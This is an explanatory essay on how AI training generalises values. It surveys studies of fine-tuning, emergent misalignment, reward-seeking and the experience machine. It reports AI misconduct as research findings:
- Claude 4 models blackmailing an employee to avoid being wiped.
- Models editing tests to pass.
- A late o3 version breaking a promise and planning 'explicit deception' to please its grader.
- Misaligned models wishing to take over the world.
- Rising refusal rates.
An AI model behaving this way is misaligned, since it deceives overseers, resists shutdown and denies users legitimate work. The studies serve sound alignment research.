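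User3760 doesn't exist, so no one can check the answer with them either. *PRISM-X* (2026) avoids this problem by having people compare responses from models personalised to their own earlier preferences. In a version of the benchmark with real users, researchers could separate the features, record what each person chose, and then ask whether they stood by the choice.

### How people handle ambiguous examples

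No one gave people the models' task of inferring the user's preferred value from examples. The crowdworkers who scored 91% already knew that value, so their score doesn't show whether they would have inferred it.

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and language models the same ambiguous examples, though the rules to be inferred concerned simple features of sentences rather than values. With two examples and no useful instruction, people generally did no better than guessing, except on negation. When the intended rule was whether a sentence contained a "not", they got every answer right, even though the examples fitted a rule about proper names equally well, so people evidently have inductive biases too. As more examples revealed the rule, the best language model identified it more reliably than people did.

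People's biases in generalizing can differ from those of models. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw one number from an unknown set generalized from it using both rules and similarity, while a GPT model mostly failed to go beyond the single example. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' test, people might follow the value more often than the models did, but only an experiment could show this.

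### From prompts to training

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a replication or scores for newer models by early December 2026. Current models can reason for far more than 50 words, which might help them notice the value, although the short rationales lowered scores and often focused on the surface features.

It is also unclear what the results imply about the values a model acquires in training. A model can predict that user3760 wants regular updates without caring about updates itself, just as a shop assistant can predict a customer's taste without sharing it. Ashkinaze and colleagues regard their test as measuring the inductive biases that models have already picked up from their training data, and leave fine-tuning to future work. It may be possible to change those biases, since Anthropic found that two models given identical fine-tuning on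 cheese preferences developed different broader values, depending on the documents each had trained on beforehand.

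## Fine-tuning a language model on one value and testing it on others

Anthropic's cheese experiment suggests that the text a language model has already been trained on affects what it learns from later examples. That text might therefore lead the model to extrapolate as intended where the fine-tuning data alone would not.

The case of pleasure and consent shows why this hope is reasonable. The raters never saw one without the other, but novelists, judges and advice columnists have described thousands of such situations, and mostly condemn pleasure without consent. A model that has learned this pattern may need only a few examples of decent behaviour, because the examples only have to indicate which of the many things it has already learned about people should guide its answers.

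Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) suggest how this could work in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text well, a model has to learn how characters of many kinds think and act, from real people to fictional robots. Later training selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would answer that way, and the model carries that character's other traits into new situations.

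On the same account, the examples could select the wrong character, because human writing is full of con artists and murderous computers. It also contains many decent people who disagree. Some would condemn the doctor who secretly erases a painful memory, and others wouldn't. Examples of kindness and honesty may rule out the con artist without settling that disagreement.

### One value at a time

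In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured how training a model on one value changes its behaviour on others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. These include giving honest feedback on creative work, respecting a user's chosen approach after voicing concerns, and preferring reversible outcomes to irreversible ones.

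They trained four base models (models that had only been pretrained), two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each training run used a single value and one of two methods. Direct preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, without a separate reward model. This method used 4,000 pairs per value from existing preference datasets, which had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the values. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce 5,000 answers per value, written by another language model that was instructed to put that value above everything else.

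Each of the roughly 11,000 test scenarios set two of the values against each other. In one, a gardener in Charlotte has heard the first frost warning and wants a simple yes or no on whether to prune the roses today. The model can answer confidently or say that the answer depends on local conditions. A language model rated how well each response served a given value, and the score for that value, from 0 to 1, was the average over all the scenarios involving it.

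Suppose a model's score for value v₂ is a before it trains on value v₁, and a′ afterwards. The effect of v₁ on v₂ is

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / (1 − a), if a′ is at least a

G(v₁, v₂) = (a′ − a) / a, if a′ is less than a

A positive effect is the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved, and a negative effect is the share of its original score that it lost. If training on honest feedback raised the score for respecting users' choices from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect would be 0.5, because the score rose by half the distance to 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 would be an effect of −0.5. The measure gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. For example, a rise of 0.05 counts as 0.5 when it starts from 0.9 but only 0.1 when it starts from 0.5. This matters little here, because ranking the effects by simple differences in score gives nearly the same order.

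For each model and method, the results form a table with one row for each of the 49 trained values and one column for each of the 66 tested values. Training usually strengthened the target value, with average effects between 0.26 and 0.42, but it also changed other values. In the smaller Qwen model with preference training, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on other values, regardless of direction. The largest negative effect was −0.79. Direct competition between values explains little of the effect on other values, because only about 5 of the roughly 340 scenarios for each value set it against the trained value.

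### Predicting the spread

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects before training. The simplest method measures how similar the written descriptions of two values are in meaning. Another uses the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. For each value, the model writes some answers that support it and some that oppose it. The value's persona vector is the average of the activations for the supporting answers minus the average for the opposing ones. If two values have persona vectors that point in similar directions, training on one should tend to strengthen the other.

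The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 if more similar pairs always have larger effects and 0 if they tend to have neither larger nor smaller ones. The written descriptions scored 0.05, which made them nearly useless for predicting the effects, and the best methods based on activations scored 0.45. No method of this kind could have scored much above 0.89, because it gives a pair of values the same similarity in both directions, whereas training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty.

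A correlation of 0.45 means that similarity accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the rank order of the effects. That could help a developer decide which combinations of values to test first, but it is too weak to replace the tests. The failure of the descriptions matters because companies largely choose a model's values by discussing written descriptions, and two principles that look closely related in writing can still have quite different effects in training.

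Similarities between values were also largely consistent across models. The tables of similarities for the eight combinations of model and method had an average correlation of 0.84, which Liu and colleagues take as early evidence of a "value space" that different models share. The effects of training, which are distinct from these similarities, depended more on the training procedure than on the model. Different models trained by the same method had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94 between their tables of effects, but the same model trained by the two methods had correlations of only 0.60 to 0.69. The two methods also used different data, so it is unclear whether the method or the data made the difference.

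Agreement among models is weak evidence that they have learned what people intend. All four were trained on much of the same internet text, and those that shared a fine-tuning method were then trained on the same examples. If blunt people in that text are usually unkind, training on bluntness might make every model less kind, whether or not anyone wanted this. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found a clearly unwelcome link of this sort, in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

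The table doesn't show what the effects should have been. Nobody asked the people who wrote the constitution how much a model's respect for users' choices should change when the model becomes more honest.

### When bad training spreads

Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow task can make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and some expressed a wish to hurt people or take over the world. Other researchers got similar results by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The examples of flawed code contained nothing about taking over the world, so the models must have learned about it earlier, most likely during pretraining.

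Marks and colleagues explain this effect by what the training data implies about the Assistant's character. A programmer who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely. They point out that the effect disappears if the user's request in each training example explicitly asks for insecure code, in which case writing the same code is no longer a sign of malice. In another example, which doesn't involve malice, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States has 38 states, which would fit a character living in the nineteenth century.

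Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that the model takes on an evil character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, they measured how far each of 822 real user prompts was from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data got more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data, compared with −0.07 in the original models. The −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of any single answer, because the researchers averaged harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

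The same bad content produced about half as much misalignment on average when the researchers presented it as code rather than as advice. If training had given the models an evil character, the format presumably would not have mattered. When the researchers instead told models to behave maliciously, they found no consistent link between distance and harm.

Another experiment is evidence against a single internal mechanism for misaligned behavior. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the direction in its activations associated with misaligned answers reduced the rate of such answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from a version trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.3%. These results are stronger evidence against a uniform change of character than against the idea that models learn characters at all. A model might learn to play a malicious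 adviser mainly in conversations that resemble its training data. Marks and colleagues leave open how complete their account is.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from. Questions that drew harmful answers from the pretrained model tended to draw them from the fine-tuned one too, but the correlation averaged only about 0.3 on the two larger sets of questions, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. A simple statistical method that used only a model's activations on each question before the narrow fine-tuning did better, predicting between 20% and 50% of the variation in how harmful the later answers were.

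The pretraining prior influences where the damage appears, but it doesn't determine the outcome alone. Zhang and colleagues argue that if it did, a model's score on each question would be nearly the same whichever narrow dataset it was fine-tuned on, but the scores differ. They also found that training on the most popular answers to chemistry questions on a public forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the least popular ones. The popular answers don't obviously suggest a malicious character, so some of the harm may come from models losing their earlier safety training rather than from anything the new examples imply about character.

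### Changing what a model reads first

Changing the pretraining data tests the pretraining prior more directly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI behaved well in one set of documents and badly in the other.

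The researchers then gave the models questions with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, avoid shutdown or pursue some other goal against its developers' wishes. The invented documents described situations like those in about two thirds of the questions, but none like those in the rest.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, with matching documents | Bad choices, without matching documents |
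|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples also affected answers to questions without matching documents, but the bad examples did not. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text only weakly preferred the good option. Training on documents about well-behaved AI made that preference strong. All four models then went through the same chatbot training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time on the first set of questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

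This is good evidence that earlier training text affects a model's later behaviour, but documents about bad behaviour don't always make a model behave worse. After the chatbot training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI chose badly less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

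Models trained on the same data can still extrapolate differently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on the same facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distances between them. Only the random starting weights and the order of the data varied. They then fine-tuned each model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them.

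The median model got 89% of new questions of this kind right. On questions that mixed cities from the two groups, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Neither the models' performance in pretraining nor their accuracy on the familiar questions reliably predicted which would do well on the mixed ones. That depended on how a model had learned to represent the cities internally. When Yang and Park copied a good model's internal representation into two poor ones, the poor models' accuracy on mixed questions rose to 27% and 28%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs left them at around 7%.

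*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) found a related pattern in 11 language models with up to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on a new relation generalised better when it built on facts that a simple linear formula could already read from the pretrained model's activations. Both studies concern facts, which have right answers that a researcher can check. If values work the same way, two models could give the same answers to every familiar moral question and still differ on new ones because of differences that formed in pretraining.

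### Good actions and the reasons for them

Anthropic faced a practical version of this problem with its Claude 4 models, released in 2025. In a test using a fictional scenario, the model reads company emails and discovers that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The models sometimes blackmailed Kyle. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this happened mainly because the model's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In their view, when the model had to act alone with access to tools, it fell back on its pretraining prior and continued the emails as the opening of a dramatic story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

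The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests. In every example, an AI had an opportunity to do something unethical and didn't take it. This training reduced the rate of bad behaviour from 22% to 15% on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

They then added instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics, had it produce new answers to the same kind of scenario, and deleted the instructions before training. Again they kept only examples in which the AI behaved well. These answers were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Results were similar when every dataset had the same number of examples.

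A good action on its own fits many explanations. An AI that doesn't sabotage a rival may think sabotage is wrong, or may not have noticed the opportunity. An answer that gives a reason rules out some of these explanations. The comparison is imperfect because the added instructions may also have made the answers more careful in other ways. The model also writes these reasons for a reader, and they may not describe what caused its choice.

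Training on examples less similar to the tests worked at least as well. In the "difficult advice" dataset, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this text (a token is a word or part of one) reduced the rate of bad behaviour to about 1%. Examples resembling the tests needed about 85 million tokens to do the same, and the advice-trained model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the answers was crucial. When the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

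Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the prior. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI characters. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Reasons can also leave the verdict on a new case open. "Blackmail is wrong because it hurts people" and "blackmail is wrong because it overrides their wishes" both imply that a model should not blackmail Kyle, but they support opposite verdicts on the doctor and the erased memory. Training on one of these reasons could settle how a model judges that second case, but whoever wrote the training data would then have chosen the verdict, perhaps while thinking only about blackmail.

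### Training on good traits in one field

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good behaviour can generalise in much the same way as bad behaviour. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations used to reward 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model given the same amount of training on ordinary data, this model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations and scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. It did significantly worse on three.

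In a stricter test, the new conversations were all about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one set of impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. The topic of the conversations doesn't explain the improvement. When the researchers used the full range of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

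The model also became more cautious, refusing 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. Refusals can't explain all of the improvement, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. It may also have improved by learning to satisfy graders or recognise tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on 16 evaluations that used data from real use, but this still suggests that the improvement doesn't depend entirely on artificial test questions.

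It is uncertain whether pretraining will keep this much influence on a model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *the persona selection model* asks what happens as developers use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The characters a model learned from human text might then matter less, which could be good or bad.

### Familiar values in new settings

Jagadeesh and colleagues question how far their evaluations differ from the training. Giving honest medical advice and not cheating on a coding task may both depend on a general tendency towards honesty, even though they look unrelated. They regard such a shared tendency as part of their hypothesis that good behaviour varies along a fairly small number of dimensions, so that training on a few traits improves many others.

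If they are right, it is good news for cases like the chemist's new poison, where the situation is new but everyone would agree on the verdict. The tests of blackmail, cheating and power-seeking are all of this kind. People have condemned blackmail for centuries, and the only new element is that an AI is doing it. The experiments by Anthropic, OpenAI and Tice and colleagues therefore support the hope that the text a model has been trained on can help it apply a settled judgment in a setting its fine-tuning never covered. They don't test whether the model can find the intended verdict where decent people disagree or have not yet formed a view.

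The 66 values come closer to that problem, because many of the scenarios set one good thing against another. But no one has established the right balance between them, and the situations are ordinary, such as pruning roses. Liu and colleagues also had to leave out values about extreme risks to humanity, because the models refused to write the examples of bad behaviour that the method requires.

Two of the values that remained are about unfamiliar situations. One is to be cautious and admit uncertainty when a situation is new or unclear, and the other is to follow people's current guidance rather than guess at their unstated or future wishes. A model that had learned both well would not need to extrapolate correctly to an option nobody has judged, because it would ask. But it would still have to recognise that the option was new, and it might mistake erasing the patient's memory for an ordinary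 way to relieve pain.

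## Pleasing the grader or serving the user

A model that had learned only to please its graders could also have passed most of these tests of fine-tuned models. Feedback always leaves this possibility open because people tend to approve of answers that are good for them. Training that rewards approval may therefore teach a model either to do what is good for people or to do what gets approved. These aims can lead to different answers only where graders make mistakes or an option is too unfamiliar for them to judge.

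### Thirty mistakes in a thousand

Suppose graders compare 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. In 970 pairs they choose the answer that is better for the patient, and in the other 30 they choose a confident answer over a better but hesitant one. A model that always picks the better answer for the patient matches 97% of their choices, while a model that perfectly predicts the graders matches 100%. Training that rewards matching the graders' choices therefore favours the second model.

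The first model could allow for mistakes by assuming that graders pick the worse answer at random 3% of the time. It would then give the recorded choices a probability of 0.97^970 × 0.03^30, or about 1 in 2^194, while the model of the graders gives them a probability of 1. Under the usual simplicity prior, the model of the patient's good would have to be over 194 bits shorter to be more probable. With 10,000 comparisons and the same error rate, it would have to be about 1,944 bits shorter. More data of the same kind therefore strengthens the case for the wrong hypothesis, whereas in the pleasure and consent example it left the hypotheses tied. Testing on held-back comparisons doesn't help, because the same graders made those choices.

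This calculation assumes that the mistakes follow a pattern. If the 30 mistakes were random, a general model of the graders couldn't predict them, and both models would get about 97% of new choices right. The better fit also doesn't show that a model has any concept of a grader, because the rule "help the patient, but prefer confident answers" fits all 1,000 choices too.

Graders might catch some of the 30 mistakes if they saw the consequences of each answer before judging it, but correcting all of them would only make the two hypotheses fit the feedback equally well.

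### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, described this problem for systems that answer questions. Its report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, imagines an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. The AI can predict what will happen in the vault in great detail, but its owners see only the camera footage. To find out more, they train a second component to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can check its answers only when they already know the truth.

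The component might learn to report what the AI knows, which the report calls direct translation, or to work out and report what a person watching the footage would believe, which it calls human simulation. Both methods give the same answers in every case the owners judge correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

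According to the report, training may not favour the translator, even though honest reporting sounds simple. A very capable AI may represent the world in concepts unlike ours, which would make translation complicated, while simulating a person may be much simpler. Any mistake the owners make in the training data also favours the simulator.

The diamond is either in the vault or not, so there is a clear right answer, unlike in many disputes about values. But nobody can reward the right answer when the owners are fooled.

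### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the aim of pleasing the grader from the aim of serving the user in language models. They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs and checked whether the behaviour changed too.

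Telling a model in the prompt what its grader likes doesn't work well, because the model may treat the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. The researchers therefore fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and news articles. The documents described what someone wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the models couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

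Most of the documents concerned harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In one invented transcript, OpenAI's leadership called double quotes a commitment. Other documents described the preferences of the automated grader or of people who use coding assistants, or the style favored by European Union law. The researchers expected EU law to have little influence and included it as a control.

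At first they gave each model the preferences of only one of these authorities, but the results were hard to interpret. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. In the final design, each model learned that two authorities wanted opposite things, and a second copy learned the reverse. If R is the share of programs that use double quotes, the result for the grader and users is

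gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader more than with users. The logit puts changes near 0% or 100% on the same scale as changes near 50%.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured authority in every case. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, partly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

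### Four stages of o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. Each version needed 36 fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict.

Later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other authorities, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed little, so they hadn't simply become more sensitive to what any authority wanted. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but smaller and less certain on two of the other main sets of tasks.

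Choosing the quotation marks the grader prefers is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about whether honesty mattered more than finishing the task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

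| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions broke the promise more often in the first column than in the second, the opposite of what a model that served its developers would do. Switching from the second column to the first multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early version and 68 for the late one. The late version was also more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who tested it only in that case would have thought that training had improved its character.

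In one hand-picked transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasoned that the grader would run tests that an honest answer would fail, and called its plan "explicit deception". The versions differed in the same way on a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

Training that rewards cheating can have a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding problems where it could get full marks by editing the tests. On one style choice, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that cheated. For the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, which suggests the models had developed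 a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

### Why varied training might favour the grader

The o3 results don't explain why reward-seeking increased, or how other training would affect it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for such questions. It quantifies how different training pressures make a trait, such as reasoning about the grader, more or less common.

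A simple case of this kind of accounting appears in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When each answer shows a fixed amount of the trait, one step of training changes the trait's average level by

change = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies that answer's probability. The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader, and a training step makes those answers 1.5 times as likely. Their share then rises to 15%, and the covariance is 0.05. The increase is the same whether the reasoning caused the reward or only accompanied something else that did.

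Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking. For example, suppose a developer has enough computing power for 100,000 practice attempts. If they all go to one task, the model has plenty of chances to learn tricks that work only there. If they are spread evenly over 1,000 tasks, the model has only 100 attempts to learn the tricks specific to each task. But it could use all 100,000 attempts to practise working out what the grader will check, provided that what it learns in one task carries over to the others.

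*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simpler mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion for training that continues until the AI stops improving. Reward-seeking that is very rare at the start can come to dominate if there are enough different tasks, and if it earns more on average than ordinary problem-solving and carries over between tasks at least as well. The post calls some of its assumptions unrealistic, including that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the AI when it reasons about reward.

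But serving the user is also a strategy that works across many tasks. One commenter on the post makes a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with reward. The variety of tasks may therefore explain why a model learns a general aim instead of many separate tricks, but not why that aim would be pleasing the grader. Grading errors could explain this, because in the 30 mistaken comparisons the model is rewarded for pleasing the grader but not for serving the patient.

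If the graders made no mistakes, the model's starting point could matter more. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, reinforcement learning can amplify whichever of two equally rewarded behaviours was more common at the start. A model that mostly serves users at the start might therefore do so increasingly often. This is a reason to shape a model's character before heavy reinforcement learning, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about well-behaved AI.

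### How strong the evidence is

The o3 results show that reward-seeking can grow when developers train only for capabilities. They come from a single run without safety training, so they don't tell us how the released o3 behaves. The original gpt-oss-120b, a finished public model, also leaned towards the grader, which suggests that the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models, though that result concerned coding style rather than honesty.

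Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change more than the intended beliefs, and models often failed to recall those beliefs during complicated tasks. Differences between the documents could make one authority more convincing than another, which could distort the results for any one version of o3. Those differences are less likely to explain a change between versions, since all versions were trained on the same documents. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later versions simply absorbed the documents better, but concluded that neither this nor the other explanations they examined adequately accounted for the trend. They worry that more capable models may notice that a belief was implanted and hide how they would otherwise act on it.

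The effect doesn't seem to be universal. In a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is encouraging, but Højmark and colleagues warn that finding no effect in a new model may only mean that the setup didn't suit it. They had to adjust their own documents and training many times to get reliable results.

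Developers may also be able to make pursuing the intended aim earn as much reward as pleasing the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says it is far from certain that training will produce models motivated by reward or similar goals, and points to inoculation prompting. With this technique, developers tell the model during training that exploiting the grader is acceptable in that task, so a model that cheats is following instructions. Explicit requests for insecure code in the training examples prevented emergent misalignment in much the same way.

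Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded honesty and other good traits directly, which improved behaviour well beyond the training topics. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. Giving a model trained this way contrastive beliefs about its grader would help show whether it had adopted those traits as aims or only learned that graders like them.

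### Options that no grader can judge

When there is no grader, "do what gets approved" doesn't determine an answer. A model might give the answer its usual grader would approve, and a confident tone would impress that grader. It might instead give the answer that a grader who had studied the option for years would approve. Or, if it had sought approval only to protect some other goal, it might stop seeking approval and pursue that goal.

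*Physics of RL* notes that a reward-seeker could behave well in unfamiliar situations if it did what a good reward model would reward there. In the diamond case, a good grader would base its reward on whether the diamond was still in the vault. But good graders could disagree about the doctor who erases a painful memory, and a model that aimed only to please a good grader would still have to choose between them.

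## The experience machine and unfamiliar combinations of familiar goods

A grader can try to value an unfamiliar option by listing its familiar features, deciding what each is worth and adding up the results. People do something like this when they compare flats by rent, size and distance from work. De Font-Reaulx's formula for inferring values similarly adds up an outcome's effects on everything else a person cares about. If adding always worked, a value model that had learned the worth of each familiar good could judge any new combination of them.

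Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, described an option that he expected people to refuse even though it was full of familiar pleasures. A machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you float in a tank. You pick your experiences from a large library, and once inside you believe they are real. Nozick used the example to argue against hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse for the person living it.

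Nozick thought that people want to do things as well as experience doing them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he doubted that someone who has spent years in a tank is brave, kind or witty. He then imagined more machines to satisfy these wants. A transformation machine would give you any character you liked, and a result machine would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He still found something missing, and suspected that it was living one's own life.

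Someone who judges a life by adding up the values of its separate goods can still refuse the experience machine. Suppose an ordinary life scores 5 for pleasure and 6 for contact with reality, while life in the machine scores 10 and 0. The ordinary life is better, with a total of 11 against 10. But a value model trained on ordinary lives might never learn that contact with reality counts, because in those lives it usually occurs together with pleasure, as when someone enjoys the company of a real friend. Nozick's extra machines also suggest that people may be unable to list everything they would miss.

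### Whether people really refuse

Dan Weijers gave Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students for *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), and 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. Many seem to have answered a different question, since about a third of those who refused the machine rejected some condition of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*. In a later study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the scenario in some such way, compared with 39% of other people.

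Felipe De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the choice by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to leave. Each version was answered by 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard attributes these results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

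The Monaco result is more informative than the prison result, since anyone might prefer a pleasant illusion to prison. But the philosopher Basil Smith pointed out that leaving the machine means losing everyone you know, so people might stay because they want to keep their friends, which isn't a bias.

Weijers tried to remove the status quo altogether. His students advised a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine far more. About 55% of 77 students said Boris should choose the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers attributes 16 points of the 40-point difference from Nozick's scenario to rewording the story to prevent irrelevant worries, 12 to having students choose for a stranger, and 12 to removing the status quo. Status quo bias therefore seems real, but it may explain only a minority of the difference.

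Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. In this version, 73 of 81 people chose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that Rowland didn't let people call the two lives equal. Even someone who is 99% sure that reality has no value in itself should choose it if they would be just as happy. However, Rowland asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference.

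Weijers asked American adults online whether they should accept an experience machine for themselves. Of 140 people, 42% thought they should. He told another 101 that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so they would never meet again in reality or in a machine. In that group, 68% thought they should accept.

| Researcher | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
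| Weijers | Nozick's original scenario | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or leave for wealth in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, with the machine much more enjoyable | 77 | 55% |
| Rowland | For Boris, with both lives equally happy | 81 | 10% |
| Weijers | For oneself, with a much more enjoyable machine | 140 | 42% |
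| Weijers | The same, after family and friends have plugged in | 101 | 68% |

Adding up the values of separate goods can explain most of this pattern. Someone who gives a real life 3 extra points will choose it when both lives are equally pleasant, and will choose the machine when it offers more than 3 extra points of pleasure. Rowland describes a similar view, on which reality matters but a large amount of pleasure matters more. Addition can also explain the jump from 42% to 68%. In the first version, "contact with reality" covers two separate goods, living in the real world and being with your family and friends. In the second, real life doesn't include your family and friends, so you lose less by leaving it.

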